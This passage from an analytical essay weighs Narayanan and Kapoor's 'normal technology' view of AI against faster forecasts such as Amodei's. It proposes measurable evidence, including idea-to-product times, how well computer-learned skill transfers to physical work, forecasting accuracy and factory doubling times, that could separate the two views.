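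*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that an AI that redesigns itself can't remove bottlenecks that lie outside it, such as a missing measurement or a law. It also distinguishes intelligence from power. Modern people have far more control over nature than their distant ancestors had, with almost the same genes, because they have inherited better tools and institutions.

Supporters of faster forecasts reply that a superhuman AI programmer might also have learned to plan, catch errors and manage long projects, which are useful skills elsewhere. The evidence is mixed. The best models chose computer experiments more efficiently than human experts but often made mistakes on problems from real laboratories. Some skill evidently carries over, but less than the results on computers suggest.

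The self-driving example also overstates the delay for a project that wants power. Car companies had to satisfy regulators and avoid killing pedestrians, while a military project could crash a thousand drones in a desert. A leading project also needs only its own laboratories and factories to adopt its AI, not millions of businesses. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is therefore much stronger about how soon AI will transform an economy than about what one determined organisation could do with it. Even that organisation would need experience with real opponents, which desert tests can't provide.

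### What evidence would separate the two views?

Impressive new models won't settle the question. Narayanan and Kapoor expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so they don't count a breakthrough as evidence against their view or a disappointing release as evidence for it. Rapid progress in mathematics or programming is also consistent with both views, because those fields involve little physical waiting.

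The time from an idea to a working physical product would be more informative. On both views, the thinking part of a project will shrink as AI gets faster. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, the total time should then level off, as it does at about 30 weeks in the 100-week example. If Amodei is right, it should keep falling because AI is finding quicker tests and needing fewer rounds. Researchers could check by following similar products, such as successive batteries or antibodies, through several generations of AI models.

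They could also measure whether skill gained on computers carries over to physical work. A laboratory could give a model an unfamiliar physical job and count how many real attempts it needs to match an experienced worker, then repeat the test with a newer model that has had more training on computers but no more physical practice. If the newer model needed far fewer attempts, that would support the idea that a leader could master the physical world from a data centre. Narayanan and Kapoor hope to turn their Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which compares AI agents, into an early warning system for abilities that could transform particular fields, though they expect other barriers to remain even after AI has those abilities.

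They predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, which is fairly easy to check. The AI systems that matched superforecasters in 2026 haven't yet refuted this. A large and lasting AI advantage would refute it, and would also suggest that the leading project could plan around its opponents with less trial and error.

For the industrial route, the most useful figures are building times and doubling times. If AI-managed crews cut the construction of a chip factory from 19 months to six, or if robot output began doubling every four months instead of every ten, a six-month lead would be worth much more than it is now. Rivals could also see such changes in building permits, equipment orders and satellite pictures.
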